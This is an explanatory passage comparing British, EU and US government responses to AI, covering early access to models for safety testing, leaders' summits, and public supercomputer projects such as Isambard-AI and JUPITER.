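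Late access to models was a European problem in a looser sense, because it affected both the EU institutions and most member states. Britain avoided it, which shows that a middle-sized country could. The US government also had an institute for testing models from late 2023, and the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. This was easier because both companies are American, so the US case is weaker evidence than the British one.

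Britain's leadership also took up AI earlier, with Sunak's summit taking place three years before the Dublin meeting. Von der Leyen and Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, attended that summit, so some European leaders had already discussed the subject, but they did not hold a similar discussion among themselves until Dublin.

Investment is the hardest response to compare, since private companies pay for most American data centres. Public supercomputers allow a rough comparison between Britain and the EU. Britain chose Bristol as the site for its Isambard-AI supercomputer in September 2023 and fully opened it 22 months later, with about 5,400 advanced chips. The EU chose the German town of Jülich for its JUPITER supercomputer in June 2022 and opened it 39 months later, with about 24,000 chips of the same type.

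Europe was slower but built a system more than four times as large. Britain's single budget also made it easier to reverse decisions. In August 2024 a new government cancelled an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, and ten months later it revived the project.
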